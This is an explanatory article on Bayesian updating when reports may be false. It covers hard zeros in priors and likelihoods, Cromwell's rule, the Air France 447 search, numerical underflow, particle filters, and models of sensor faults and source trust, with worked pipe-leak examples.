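# Faulty and adversarial observations in Bayesian updating

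## How one false report can eliminate the true hypothesis

In Bayesian updating, a learner starts with a list of hypotheses, each a candidate description of the world, and assigns each one a probability. When an observation arrives, the learner raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted it well and lowers the others. With enough observations, and a correct account of how they arise, nearly all the probability usually ends up on the true hypothesis.

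Most observations reach the learner as reports, meaning the outputs of sensors or the statements of informants, and these may be false. A thermometer can stick, a witness can misremember, or somebody can edit a database. A learner that treats every report as certainly true can assign the true hypothesis probability zero after a single false report, and no later evidence will raise that probability.

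### Bayes' rule in odds form

The probability of a hypothesis before an observation is its prior, and its probability afterwards is its posterior. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability that the observation would have if the hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule connects the three, and it is easiest to follow in odds, that is, in ratios between the probabilities of two hypotheses:

prior odds × ratio of likelihoods = posterior odds

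Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, gives a medical example in which one patient in five has a disease, so the prior odds of sick to healthy are 1 : 4. A test comes back positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, so a positive result is three times as likely for a sick patient as for a healthy one. Multiplying (1 : 4) by (3 : 1) gives posterior odds of 3 : 4, which is a 3/7 (about 43%) probability that a patient who tests positive is sick. A test with rates of 60% and 20% would move the odds by the same amount, because only the ratio of the likelihoods matters.

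With more than two hypotheses, the learner multiplies each prior by the corresponding likelihood and then divides every product by the sum of all the products, so that the new probabilities add up to 1:

P(H | report) = P(report | H) × P(H) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all hypotheses)

The posterior then serves as the prior for the next report. If the reports are independent given each hypothesis, a hypothesis's weight after many reports is its original prior times the likelihood of each report under that hypothesis. If any of these likelihoods is zero, the product is zero, however large the other factors are.

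### A leak in one of eight pipe segments

A pipe has eight segments, numbered 1 to 8, and it leaks in segment 3. The learner gives each segment a prior of 1/8. A sensor answers yes or no to three questions: "Is it in 1–4?", "Is it in 1, 2, 5 or 6?" and "Is it in an odd segment?" The true answers are yes, no and yes. Each of the eight possible combinations of answers fits exactly one segment, so three truthful answers are enough to locate the leak.

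Suppose the learner trusts the sensor fully, so a segment that agrees with an answer gets a likelihood of 1 and a segment that disagrees gets 0. The sensor falsely answers "no" to "Is it in 1–4?" and answers the other two questions correctly. The learner then asks the 1–4 question again and gets a correct answer.

| Report | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
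| In 1–4? "No" (false) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| In 1, 2, 5 or 6? "No" (true) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Odd? "Yes" (true) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| In 1–4? "Yes" (true) | 0/0 | 0/0 | 0/0 | 0/0 | 0/0 | 0/0 | 0/0 | 0/0 |

After three reports the learner is certain of segment 7. The reports don't look suspicious, because a working sensor would also give "no, no, yes" for a leak in segment 7. The correct answers to "Is it in 1, 2, 5 or 6?" and "Is it in an odd segment?" are the same for segments 3 and 7, so the learner could repeat those two questions a thousand times, get a true answer every time and remain certain of segment 7.

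The contradiction appears only when the learner repeats the 1–4 question. A truthful "yes" gives segment 7 a likelihood of 0. It gives segments 1 to 4 a likelihood of 1, but their priors are already 0. Every product is therefore 0, and so is their sum, which leaves the undefined division 0/0. In odds form, the false report changed segment 3 against segment 7 from 1 : 1 to 0 : 1. The truthful repeat multiplies this by 1 : 0, giving 0 : 0, which is also undefined. On a computer, floating-point division returns "not a number", which then spreads through every later calculation. Skipping any update with a zero sum prevents this but is worse in one respect, because the program discards the report that exposed the error and continues to assign segment 7 a probability of 1.

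The learner's arithmetic is correct. Philosophers call this kind of update conditionalization, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks it into steps that match the table: setting the probability of every possibility incompatible with the evidence to zero, then rescaling the rest so they sum to 1. The learner's mistake was to conditionalize on "the leak is not in 1–4", which is false, when its only evidence was that a sensor had reported this.

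Rescorla (2016), in *On the Proper Formulation of Conditionalization*, calls this misplaced certainty and notes that many standard statements of the rule leave it out. They describe what a person "learns" or "observes", which implies that the evidence is true, so they do not apply to the learner in the pipe example. Rescorla wants a formulation that does, since the evidence in working science consists of things like readings from ammeters, scales and timers, any of which can be wrong. Dutch book arguments, the usual defence of the rule, are meant to show that a person who updates in any other way can be led into bets that lose money whatever happens. Rescorla notes that the familiar versions of these arguments also assume that the newly certain proposition is true, so someone who builds a learner for fallible sensors cannot use them to justify treating a reading as a fact.

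### Zeros in the prior, zeros in the likelihood, and Cromwell's rule

A hard zero is a probability of exactly zero, so multiplying it by later likelihoods cannot change it. A learner can end up with one in two ways.

A hypothesis can get a probability of zero from the prior or from the likelihood. Suppose the owner of the pipe replaced segment 3 last month, so the engineer who sets up the learner leaves that segment off the list. Its prior is then zero, and no report, true or false, can raise it. In the second case, segment 3 starts at 1/8, but the sensor model (the learner's assumptions about how likely each report is in each state of the world) gives a "no" to the 1–4 question zero probability when the leak is in segment 3. This does no harm until such a "no" arrives. The posterior for segment 3 then falls to zero and becomes the next prior, so from that point the second case is the same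 as the first.

A zero in the prior is still worth distinguishing from a zero in the likelihood, because an inspector finds them in different places. The zero in the prior is visible before any data come in. To find one in the likelihood, the inspector has to check every possible report against every hypothesis in the sensor model.

The bias of a coin is a continuous quantity. If a learner spreads its probability evenly over all possible biases, the exact value 0.5 has probability zero, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and so does every other exact value. The learner can still converge on 0.5 because every small interval around it has positive probability. It cannot converge on the true value if a whole region around that value has probability zero.

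The best-known precaution is Cromwell's rule, which is to give a prior probability of 0 or 1 only to logical truths and falsehoods. The statistician Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley would leave some probability even for the moon being made of green cheese. It can be as small as one in a million, but if it were zero, no number of cheese samples brought back from the moon could change the learner's mind. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1*, an entry in an online reference work on reasoning and mathematics, explains this in terms of odds, since 0 : 1 times any finite likelihood ratio is still 0 : 1. On a logarithmic scale, a probability of zero is minus infinity, and adding any finite number of finite updates leaves it there.

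The learner in the pipe example obeyed Cromwell's rule by giving every segment a prior probability of 1/8. The rule didn't protect segment 3 because it only covers priors, and the zero came from the likelihood. Even if the learner had started 99.9% sure of segment 3, the false report would have reduced that probability to zero. Arbital adds that a learner who starts without certainties will never become certain, but only for observations "involving finite probabilities", and a sensor model containing zeros breaks that condition.

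Conditionalization also conflicts with what philosophers call regularity, the norm that every logically possible proposition should have a probability above zero. The first update violates this norm because becoming certain of the evidence means giving its negation a probability of zero. For a yes-or-no sensor, the precaution against eliminating the true hypothesis therefore has to go into the sensor model, as a positive error rate in place of zero.

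The search for Air France flight 447 shows the risk of trusting a report completely. After the aircraft crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, two ships spent 31 days listening for the acoustic beacons attached to its flight recorders and heard nothing. A learner that treated this silence as proof that the wreck was not in the area covered would have set the probability of that whole area to zero.

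In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe how they accounted for the beacons' silence in a probability map that French accident investigators requested in 2010. They capped the chance of detecting a working beacon within 1,730 metres at 0.9, because manufacturers' figures tend to be optimistic. Survival data from earlier crashes gave each beacon a 0.8 chance of still working. If the two beacons survived or failed independently, the chance of hearing at least one was 0.92. If they always survived or failed together, it was 0.72. The team used a weighted average of 0.77, and so multiplied the probability of each covered location by 0.23.

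That factor divided the odds of a covered spot against an uncovered one by a little more than four, a change that later evidence could easily reverse. Because the analysts doubted the beacons, they also drew a second map on the assumption that neither had worked. In April 2011 a new search found the wreck within a week, in an area that the ships had covered and that the second map marked as highly probable. Investigators tested a recovered beacon on a fully charged battery, and it gave no signal. Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, concluded that the searchers would not have found the wreck if they had ruled out the covered area. Stone (2014), in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper*, confirmed that the listening ships had passed over the right place.

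The same analysis also contained a zero in the prior, which was correct. Stone and colleagues gave no probability to locations more than 40 nautical miles from the last known position, because the timing of the aircraft's final messages meant that it could not have flown further.

### Numbers so small that they act as zeros

A sensor model with no zeros can still produce the same failure. Suppose the sensor on the pipe gives a distance in metres instead of a yes or no. The segments are 10 metres long, so the middle of segment 3 is at 25 metres and the middle of segment 7 is at 65. The learner assumes Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 4 metres. A faulty reading of 65 metres is then 40 metres, or ten standard deviations, from the middle of segment 3.

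The height of a Gaussian curve falls off as e^(−z²/2), where z is the distance from the centre in standard deviations. At z = 10 the factor is e^(−50), about 2 × 10^(−22), and a single report multiplies the odds of segment 3 against segment 7 by that factor. If later reports each favoured segment 3 by 3 to 1, as strongly as the positive test favoured sickness in the medical example, it would take 46 of them to bring the odds back to even. For most of that time the learner would be almost certain of the wrong segment. Nobody has good grounds for a number as small as e^(−50), because it comes from extending the Gaussian formula far beyond the data it was fitted to, and no calibration run is long enough to measure such rare errors in a real sensor.

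Computers round very small numbers to zero. *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (Blanchard, Higham and Higham, 2019) lists the smallest positive number that each of several formats can store. In double precision, the usual format for scientific work, it is 4.94 × 10^(−324), whose natural logarithm is about −744. Fifteen misses of ten standard deviations multiply a hypothesis's weight by e^(−750), which the computer stores as 0. Three such misses are enough in single precision, where the logarithm's limit is about −103, and one is enough in half precision, where it is −16.6.

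Rounding can also remove every hypothesis at once, without any false report. Suppose a program multiplies likelihoods and never rescales. After 1,075 reports with a probability of one half each, the weight of even the true hypothesis has rounded to zero in double precision, and the next normalisation divides zero by zero.

The standard remedy is to store the logarithms of the weights and add them instead of multiplying the weights. To normalise, the program subtracts the largest logarithm from all of them before converting back. For example, if two hypotheses have log weights of −800 and −805, converting them directly gives 0 for both. After subtraction the log weights are 0 and −5, which convert to 1 and 0.0067, giving posteriors of 99.3% and 0.7%. Blanchard and colleagues show that this shifted calculation is about as accurate as the direct one, and that any term that still rounds to zero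 is too small to affect the sum.

A hypothesis whose weight is too small to affect the sum may still matter later, so the program has to carry the log weights forward. If it instead converts them to ordinary probabilities and saves those as its next prior, any hypothesis that rounded to zero stays at zero. Logarithms do not help if the likelihood itself was zero, because its logarithm is minus infinity and stays there whatever the program adds.

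**Particle filters.** Some problems have too many hypotheses to list, such as every position and heading a robot could have in a building. A particle filter keeps a finite sample of them, called particles. In each round, it moves the particles to reflect how the world has probably changed and weights each one by how likely it makes the new observation. It then resamples, drawing a new set from the old one with replacement and in proportion to weight, so heavy particles multiply and light ones tend to disappear. *Particle Filter Made Simple* (2025) sums up the procedure as Bayes' rule in sampled form.

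Resampling can eliminate hypotheses that have small but nonzero weights. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025), which applies particle methods to language models, gives an example with four particles weighted 0.96, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01. The chance that all four draws pick the heaviest particle is 0.96⁴, or about 85%, and this would eliminate the other three hypotheses after one round. The paper attributes such losses to overconfident or badly calibrated observation models.

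In the pipe example, after the ten-standard-deviation miss, even a filter with a million particles would keep an expected total of about 2 × 10^(−16) particles on segment 3, which in practice means none. The 46 favourable reports that could in theory have restored the segment's probability then have no particles there to reweight. *Generative Model Proposal based Particle Filtering for Data Assimilation* (2026) describes a complete collapse onto one particle as unrecoverable. *On particle filters applied to electricity load forecasting* (2012) treats an observation as missing when it would make the sample collapse, because this took less computation than resampling until the particles fit.

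A particle filter can even lose the truth when every report is accurate. In *Robust Monte Carlo Localization for Mobile Robots*, Thrun, Fox and colleagues (2000) simulated a robot that had to locate an object with its camera, using 1,000 particles and 100 steps, and varied the sensor noise from 1% to 50%. The filter did best at 10% to 20% noise. Its error grew when the sensor was noisier than that, as expected, but also when the sensor was more accurate.

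This happens because there are gaps between the particles. A very precise sensor gives near-zero likelihood to everything outside a small neighbourhood of the truth. If no particle is in that neighbourhood when the robot first sights the object, the update eliminates the nearly correct particles along with those far from the truth. In one such run, the filter's estimate ended up 394 centimetres from the object, compared with 36 centimetres in a successful run with a noisier sensor. The standard filter fails completely with a perfect sensor. Thrun and colleagues reduced the error by assuming more noise than the sensor really had, but this discards some of the sensor's information.

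### When elimination is the right method

If a report cannot be false, zero is the correct likelihood for any hypothesis that contradicts it, and using a small positive number instead only slows the learner down. Eliminating hypotheses then gives the exact posterior, which is the prior restricted to the surviving hypotheses and rescaled. With a uniform prior, the learner needs to remember only which hypotheses remain. A well-chosen yes-or-no question halves the list, so three questions are enough to find the right segment among eight, and twenty are enough for a million.

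Machine learning has long used learners that work this way. *Logical settings for concept learning from incomplete examples in First Order Logic* describes the version space, which Tom Mitchell proposed in 1982 for learning a concept from noise-free examples. Each example eliminates the hypotheses that conflict with it, and these are never restored.

A learner can eliminate hypotheses quickly even without choosing its questions carefully. *Simple and Fast Algorithms for Interactive Machine Learning with Random Counter-examples* (2018) analyses a learner that proposes a hypothesis drawn at random from those remaining, and a teacher that responds with a random example on which the proposal is wrong. On average, each counter-example removes at least half of the remaining hypotheses, so the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the initial number of hypotheses. The learner can sometimes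 check a counter-example itself. For instance, if the counter-example is a list that a sorting program supposedly leaves out of order, the learner can run the program on that list.

A label typed in by a person or a reading from an instrument usually offers no such check, which makes efficient elimination a liability. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022) works with Popper, a system that searches for logical rules to fit a set of labelled examples. When a candidate rule accounts for none of the positive examples, Popper discards it along with all larger programs built from more specific versions of it. This pruning makes the search manageable, but when examples are wrongly labelled, it can remove valuable parts of the hypothesis space, including programs that Popper has never tried.

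## Modelling the sensor: updating on the report instead of on what it says

The learner in the pipe example took the sensor's "no" as a fact about the leak. To update on the answer itself, the learner needs the probability of a "no" for a leak in each segment, including those where "no" would be false. If these probabilities are all above zero, a single "no" can't eliminate any segment.

Even a true report can mislead a learner that ignores how the report came about. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) gives an example with a fair die. Somebody rolls it and announces either "it is one of 1, 2, 3, 4" or "it is one of 3, 4, 5, 6", choosing at random when both are true. A learner that hears the first announcement and only rules out 5 and 6 gives a roll of 3 a probability of 1/4. But a roll of 3 leads to that announcement only half the time, while a roll of 1 always does. The correct probabilities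 are 1/6 for a roll of 3 and 1/3 for a roll of 1.

Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, describe updating on what a report says as conditioning in the wrong space. The "naive" space lists only the states of the world, and the "sophisticated" one also includes what the source would say in each state. For a source that never errs, they show that the naive space is good enough exactly when the report is equally probable in every state in which it is true.

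The Monty Hall puzzle violates this condition. A contestant picks door 1, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to show a goat. If the car is behind door 2, the host had to open door 3. If it is behind door 1, he could have opened door 2 or door 3. If he chooses between them at random, he is twice as likely to open door 3 when the car is behind door 2 as when it is behind door 1, so the contestant should switch. Updating in the naive space is even riskier with a faulty sensor, because the true state may not be among those that fit the report.

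### The pipe with a 10% error rate

Suppose now that the learner expects the sensor to answer each question wrongly 10% of the time. For each answer, the likelihood is 0.9 for segments consistent with it and 0.1 for the others. The leak is still in segment 3, and the sensor again answers the 1–4 question wrongly, then the rest correctly.

| Report | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
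| Prior | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| In 1–4? "No" (false) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| In 1, 2, 5 or 6? "No" (true) | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| Odd? "Yes" (true) | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.081 | 0.009 | 0.081 | 0.009 | 0.729 | 0.081 |
| In 1–4? "Yes" (true) | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.405 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.405 | 0.045 |
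| In 1–4? "Yes" (true) | 0.081 | 0.009 | 0.729 | 0.081 | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.081 | 0.009 |

After three answers the learner still favours the wrong segment, with probability 0.729 on segment 7 and 0.081 on segment 3. The first truthful repeat, which previously produced 0/0, now makes the two segments equally likely, and the second raises segment 3 to 0.729. The odds of segment 3 against segment 7 go from 1:9 to 1:1 to 9:1.

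One truthful answer cancels one false answer whatever the error rate, as long as the rate is the same in both directions. The rate determines how confident the learner becomes. With a rate of 1%, the probability of segment 7 would have reached 0.970 after the first three answers. At 50%, the answers would carry no information.

With this remedy, the learner has to ask more questions. Three correct answers used to make it certain, but now they leave it only 72.9% sure. It needs at least nine answers to pass 99% by repeating these three questions.

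Many sensors err more often in one direction than the other, so the learner needs two error rates. If the sensor misses 10% of leaks and raises a false alarm 2% of the time, a "yes" multiplies the odds of a leak in the area by 45, and a "no" divides them by about 10. The analysts in the search for flight 447 used a one-sided model of this kind, giving silence a probability of 0.23 near the wreck and 1 elsewhere.

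### Mixing the sensor model with a fault model

A single error rate does not describe what a sensor does when it fails. A more general approach combines the nominal sensor model, which describes the sensor working as specified, with a fault model:

P(report | state) = trust × P(report | state, nominal model) + (1 − trust) × P(report | state, fault model)

Trust is the learner's probability that the nominal model produced the report. The 10% error rate is a special case in which trust is 0.8, the nominal model is a perfect sensor, and the fault model gives each answer with probability 0.5. The correct answer then has probability 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, and the wrong one 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

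*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) gives the general conversion for two-valued reports. If a fault turns "yes" into "no" with probability k and "no" into "yes" with probability m, the report is equivalent to one with trust 1 − k − m and a fault model that outputs "yes" with probability m/(k + m) whatever the truth. For the sensor with 10% missed leaks and 2% false alarms, this gives a trust of 0.88 and a fault model that outputs "yes" one time in six.

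The mixture prevents hard zeros only if the fault model gives every report a positive probability in every state. Suppose the engineer assumes that a working sensor is perfect and that a broken one always answers "no". A false "yes" then has zero probability, so receiving one would eliminate the right segment, just as before. Adding a small chance of random answers to the fault model prevents this. With numerical sensors, the same addition can limit the effect of extreme readings.

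### Independent and persistent faults

The table above assumes independent faults, meaning errors that occur by chance and separately in each report. Repeating a question corrects these errors but not a persistent fault, which recurs because the sensor is broken or stuck.

Suppose the sensor has jammed on "no" and the learner asks the 1–4 question ten times. If the learner assumes independent 10% errors, each "no" multiplies the odds against segments 1 to 4 by nine. Ten of them bring the odds to about 3.5 billion to one, so assuming a nonzero error rate has hardly protected the learner from unwarranted near-certainty.

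Now suppose the learner assigns a 10% probability to the sensor having jammed on "no" before the first question, and assumes it is always right if it hasn't jammed. The first "no" has a probability of 0.1 if the leak is in segments 1 to 4 and 1 otherwise, so the odds against those segments become 10 : 1. The next nine answers don't change the odds, because a working sensor and a jammed one would both repeat the first answer.

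In this second model the fault is a hidden variable, which the learner never observes directly but keeps probabilities for. With eight segments and two sensor conditions, the learner stores sixteen probabilities, one for each combination, and updates them all by Bayes' rule. Summing over the sensor conditions gives the probability of a leak in each segment, and summing over the segments gives the probability of a fault.

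Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, analyse a simple model of this kind. An instrument is either fully reliable or a randomiser, which gives a positive report with some fixed probability whatever the truth. In their numerical example, the prior probability that the hypothesis is true is 1/2, as is the prior probability that the instrument is reliable, and a randomiser gives a positive report half the time. The effect the instrument is meant to detect has a probability of 3/4 if the hypothesis is true and 1/4 if it is false. A positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis to 5/8, compared with 3/4 for an instrument known to be reliable.

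They also compare a second report from the same instrument with a report from a new, independent one. In their model, the repeat from the same instrument sometimes supports the hypothesis more. For example, suppose that instruments measure the hypothesis directly, that each has an 80% chance of being a randomiser, and that a randomiser gives positive reports 20% of the time. One positive report then raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 69%. A second positive report raises it to 84% if it comes from a different instrument and to 88% if it comes from the same one. A randomiser would produce two positives in a row only 4% of the time, so the repeat is good evidence that the instrument works.

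Claveau and Grenier discuss a rival model, by Claveau, in which using varied sources fails to help only when the sources are very likely to be unreliable, as they are in this example. The advantage of repetition also depends on how a broken instrument behaves. If it gets stuck on one answer instead of drawing a new one each time, a second report from it adds nothing and the probability stays at 69%. Anyone building a sensor model therefore has to find out how the sensor fails as well as how often.

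Assuming that a working sensor never errs causes a different problem. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, point out that in Bovens and Hartmann's model a single contradiction proves that the source is a randomiser. In the pipe example, a "no" followed by a "yes" to the same question would return every segment's probability to 1/8, and the learner would lose what it had gained from the other correct answers.

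The remedy is to model both kinds of fault. Suppose a working sensor makes independent errors 10% of the time, and there is a 5% chance that the sensor is broken and answers every question at random. After the five answers in the table, the probability that the sensor is broken rises to 13%, and the probability of segment 3 is 0.65 instead of 0.729.

### A range sensor that may be stuck

An exercise from a robotics course, *Probabilistic Robotics PRRO6Y, Fall 2017 Book Assignment 2.8.1* (2017), shows how a learner can come to suspect a persistent fault. A robot's sensor measures distances from 0 to 3 metres, and the true distances are spread evenly over that interval. The sensor has a 1% prior probability of being faulty, in which case it always reads below 1 metre. The robot takes several readings, all below 1 metre.

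A working sensor gives a low reading one time in three, and a faulty one gives a low reading every time. Each low reading therefore multiplies the odds of a fault by three, from 1 : 99 to 3 : 99, then 9 : 99 and so on. If the sensor is faulty, a low reading gives the robot no evidence about the distance in front of it, so the chance that the true distance is below 1 metre stays at one in three.

| Low readings in a row | Probability of a fault | Probability that the latest true distance is below 1 m |
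|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | 98% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 94% |
| 3 | 21% | 86% |
| 4 | 45% | 70% |
| 5 | 71% | 53% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 33% |

The published solution gives 99.5% after ten readings, but its program stores the prior as the first entry, so that figure belongs to nine.

These figures hold only if each reading measures a new distance. A robot standing still half a metre from a wall will keep getting low readings from a working sensor. After the first reading, a working sensor and a faulty one will both read low again, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of a fault stays at 2.9%. If the robot's program kept multiplying the odds of a fault by three, it would calculate a 99.8% probability after ten readings that the working sensor was faulty.

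A slowly moving robot falls in between. If a true distance below 1 metre is still below 1 metre at the next reading 90% of the time, each low reading after the first multiplies the odds of a fault by only 1/0.9, and ten low readings bring the probability of a fault to about 7%.

In the exercise, a faulty sensor never reads above 1 metre, so a single higher reading sets the probability of a fault to zero permanently, even if the sensor breaks a minute later. The model can avoid this by including a chance that a working sensor breaks between readings. If that chance is one in a thousand, the probability of a fault is 0.1% just before the reading that follows a high one, and seven low readings in a row are enough to raise it above two thirds.

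### Why a rare report should lower trust

As the medical example showed, only the ratio of the likelihoods matters in Bayes' rule, so multiplying the probability of a report by the same factor in every state leaves the posterior unchanged. Noor and Yang call this property Homogeneity and argue that it reflects complete trust in the sensor model. A learner who doubts the model should also consider the absolute size of the probabilities, because a report that is very improbable in every state under the model may have come from a source the model doesn't describe.

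They illustrate this with a text message asking for money. In their figures, a family member sends such a message with probability 2/3 when in need and 1/3 otherwise. For an acquaintance the probabilities are 0.0002 and 0.0001. The likelihood ratio is 2 : 1 in both cases. The fault model is a scammer, who sends the message with certainty whether or not anyone is in need. With an even prior and a trust of 0.99, the mixture gives very different results:

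| | Family member | Acquaintance |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of need, with complete trust | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Probability of need, with a trust of 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Trust after the message | 98% | 1.5% |

For the acquaintance, the calculation is (0.99 × 0.0002 + 0.01) ÷ (0.99 × 0.0003 + 0.02), or 0.502. Genuine requests are so rare that even a 1% chance of a scam outweighs them, so the message is almost no evidence of need.

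In their main result, Noor and Yang consider people who choose between bets before and after a report. They show that if these people maximise expected utility and their choices satisfy five axioms, they follow Bayes' rule with complete trust. One axiom is Homogeneity. Another is a version of the sure-thing principle, under which anyone who would prefer one bet to another under each of two sensor models should also prefer it when unsure which model is right. A third requires the relative probability of two states to depend only on how probable the report is in those two states. The other two require less informative reports to leave people closer to their priors, and beliefs to respond to evidence at all.

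If we drop Homogeneity and keep the other four axioms, people must update with exactly the mixture above, at least when there are four or more states. Their choices determine the highest level of trust consistent with those choices and, if that level is below 1, the fault model. The probabilities in the fault model may add up to less than 1, which allows for outputs that the nominal model does not include.

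The proof starts from the sure-thing axiom, which implies that if three sets of likelihoods lie on a straight line, so do the three posteriors. A theorem of projective geometry then restricts the updating rule to a ratio of linear expressions with constant terms, and under the other axioms those constants describe a fault model. Given all these axioms, the mixture is therefore the only way to update on a report without fully trusting it.

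An inspector can use Homogeneity as a test by making the report rarer in every state, while keeping the likelihood ratio fixed, and checking whether the learner's posterior changes. If it never does, the learner has no working fault model. People seem to pass this test. Noor and Yang cite a 2026 experiment by Saeed in which subjects updated less, on average, when the same evidence was rarer under both states.

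The theorem also requires the prior trust and the fault model to be the same for every sensor model that a given source might present. A learner that adjusts them case by case may violate the sure-thing axiom, and a bookmaker could then exploit it. The bookmaker offers to swap bets for a small fee while the learner is unsure which sensor model applies, then reveals the model and lets the learner swap back. Trust can still change in response to reports. Bayes' rule lowered trust in the acquaintance's message from 99% to 1.5% with the prior trust and the fault model held fixed.

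### Learning about the source and the world together

When trust depends on what a source reports, a learner with strong opinions tends to distrust sources that disagree with it. Noor and Yang prove that this can be confirmation bias. In their two-state model, a confident learner's beliefs drift on average towards the state it already favours if the real sensor is more accurate than the fault model in both states.

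Suppose a sensor is right 90% of the time. The learner gives this description a trust of 0.5 and otherwise expects coin flips, so it treats the sensor as 70% accurate. The learner starts 90% sure that a claim is true, and the sensor reports whether it is. A report of "true" raises the learner's confidence to 95.5%, and a report of "false" lowers it to 79.4%. If the learner's prior is well calibrated, the sensor reports "true" 82% of the time, so the learner's average posterior is 92.6%. A learner that knew the sensor's real accuracy would move to 98.8% or 50%, and its average would be exactly 90%.

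The drift comes from the learner's mistaken view of the sensor, and learning about trust does not cause it by itself. If coin flips really produced half the reports, the average posterior would be 90% again. Trusting a good sensor too little can therefore cause drift, even when it is meant as caution.

Prior opinions can also legitimately inform how we judge a source. If a thermometer reads 60°C in a living room, it is probably broken, but we can conclude that only because we already know how warm living rooms get. Henderson and Gebharter make the general point in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* that a charge of bias needs a standard for unbiased updating.

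The usual example of biased updating is a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and the other that it does not, and both groups became more convinced of what they already believed. *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) cites a Bayesian model that reproduces this result by assuming that readers suspect researchers of bias. But Noor and Yang show that such mixed evidence can strengthen people's opposing beliefs only if they hold different fault models. An engineer can prevent this by using the same fault model whichever hypothesis the learner currently favours.

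A second error arises when some learners simplify the calculation by storing separate probabilities for the hypothesis and the source's reliability. The two are no longer independent once a report arrives, since the report is more likely to be true if the source is good. Merdes and colleagues show that ignoring this dependence gives some evidence too much weight and some too little, and makes the result depend on the order of the reports.

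In an example using Bovens and Hartmann's model, the hypothesis and the instrument's reliability both start at probability 1/2, and an unreliable instrument is a randomiser that gives positive reports half the time. Any mixture of positive and negative reports proves that the instrument is a randomiser, so the probability of the hypothesis should stay at 0.5. A learner that stores the two probabilities separately instead reaches 0.67 after positive, negative, positive, and 0.69 after positive, positive, negative. A learner that keeps a probability for every combination of hypothesis and sensor condition avoids both errors.

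Learned trust in a sensor changes the effect of later reports. In the range-sensor example, the first low reading made a short distance 98% probable, and the fifth made it only 53% probable. Merdes and colleagues object that learning trust serves no purpose in the joint calculation, because the final result depends only on the initial trust and the reports, but every quantity in Bayesian updating depends only on the prior and the data. They also object that the initial trust may never stop mattering, which is correct whenever a fault and a real state of the world produce the same reports. The odds for the jammed pipe sensor stayed at 10 : 1 however often the learner asked, and that ratio came entirely from the prior.

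They also tested by simulation whether learning trust improves accuracy. Learners began with a trust of about two thirds and received ten reports from one source, whose accuracy ranged from 0 to 100%. Those that updated their trust were hardly more accurate than one that kept it at two thirds. None of them recognised a source that consistently lied, because consistent lies look like consistent truths to a learner that starts out trusting. The simulations used the version with separate probabilities, so they do not measure the joint calculation's accuracy, but that shortcut does not cause the difficulty with consistent liars.

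A learner can instead check reports against known outcomes. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, call this outcome-based updating, as distinct from updating trust based on the learner's own expectations. It can reveal a fault in far fewer readings. Suppose the robot points its range sensor at a wall it knows is 2 metres away, and a working sensor would read below 1 metre once in a thousand tries. One low reading then raises the probability of a fault from 1% to 91%, whereas five readings at unknown distances raised it to 71%.

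### Can a fault explain away any evidence?

A learner that can always blame the sensor might never have to change its mind. Gershman treats this as a case of an old problem in the philosophy of science. A theory makes predictions only together with auxiliary hypotheses, such as the assumption that the telescope works. When a prediction fails, a scientist can keep the theory and change an auxiliary. In the 1840s Le Verrier and Adams explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune. Le Verrier later explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit in the same way, but the planet he proposed, Vulcan, did not exist.

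Bayes' rule divides the blame. Let h be the main hypothesis and a the auxiliary one, here that the sensor works, and suppose a report shows that they cannot both be true. If every other combination of the two predicts the report with certainty, a formula by the philosopher Michael Strevens gives the result:

P(h | report) = P(h) × (1 − P(a | h)) ÷ (1 − P(a | h) × P(h))

A learner that starts 90% sure of h and 90% sure of the sensor is 47% sure of h after the report. If it starts only 50% sure of the sensor, it ends up 82% sure of h. The report always counts against h, but it counts less when the learner is less sure of the sensor.

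This formula favours h because it assumes that a broken sensor would have been certain to produce this report. If a broken sensor answers at random, the learner in the first case ends up 32% sure of h instead of 47%. The gap widens with repeated reports. After ten contrary reports, a persistent fault with random answers leaves h at about 0.1%, because random answers rarely agree ten times in a row. If the fault instead jams the sensor on that answer, h stays at 47%, because a broken sensor would be certain to give all ten reports.

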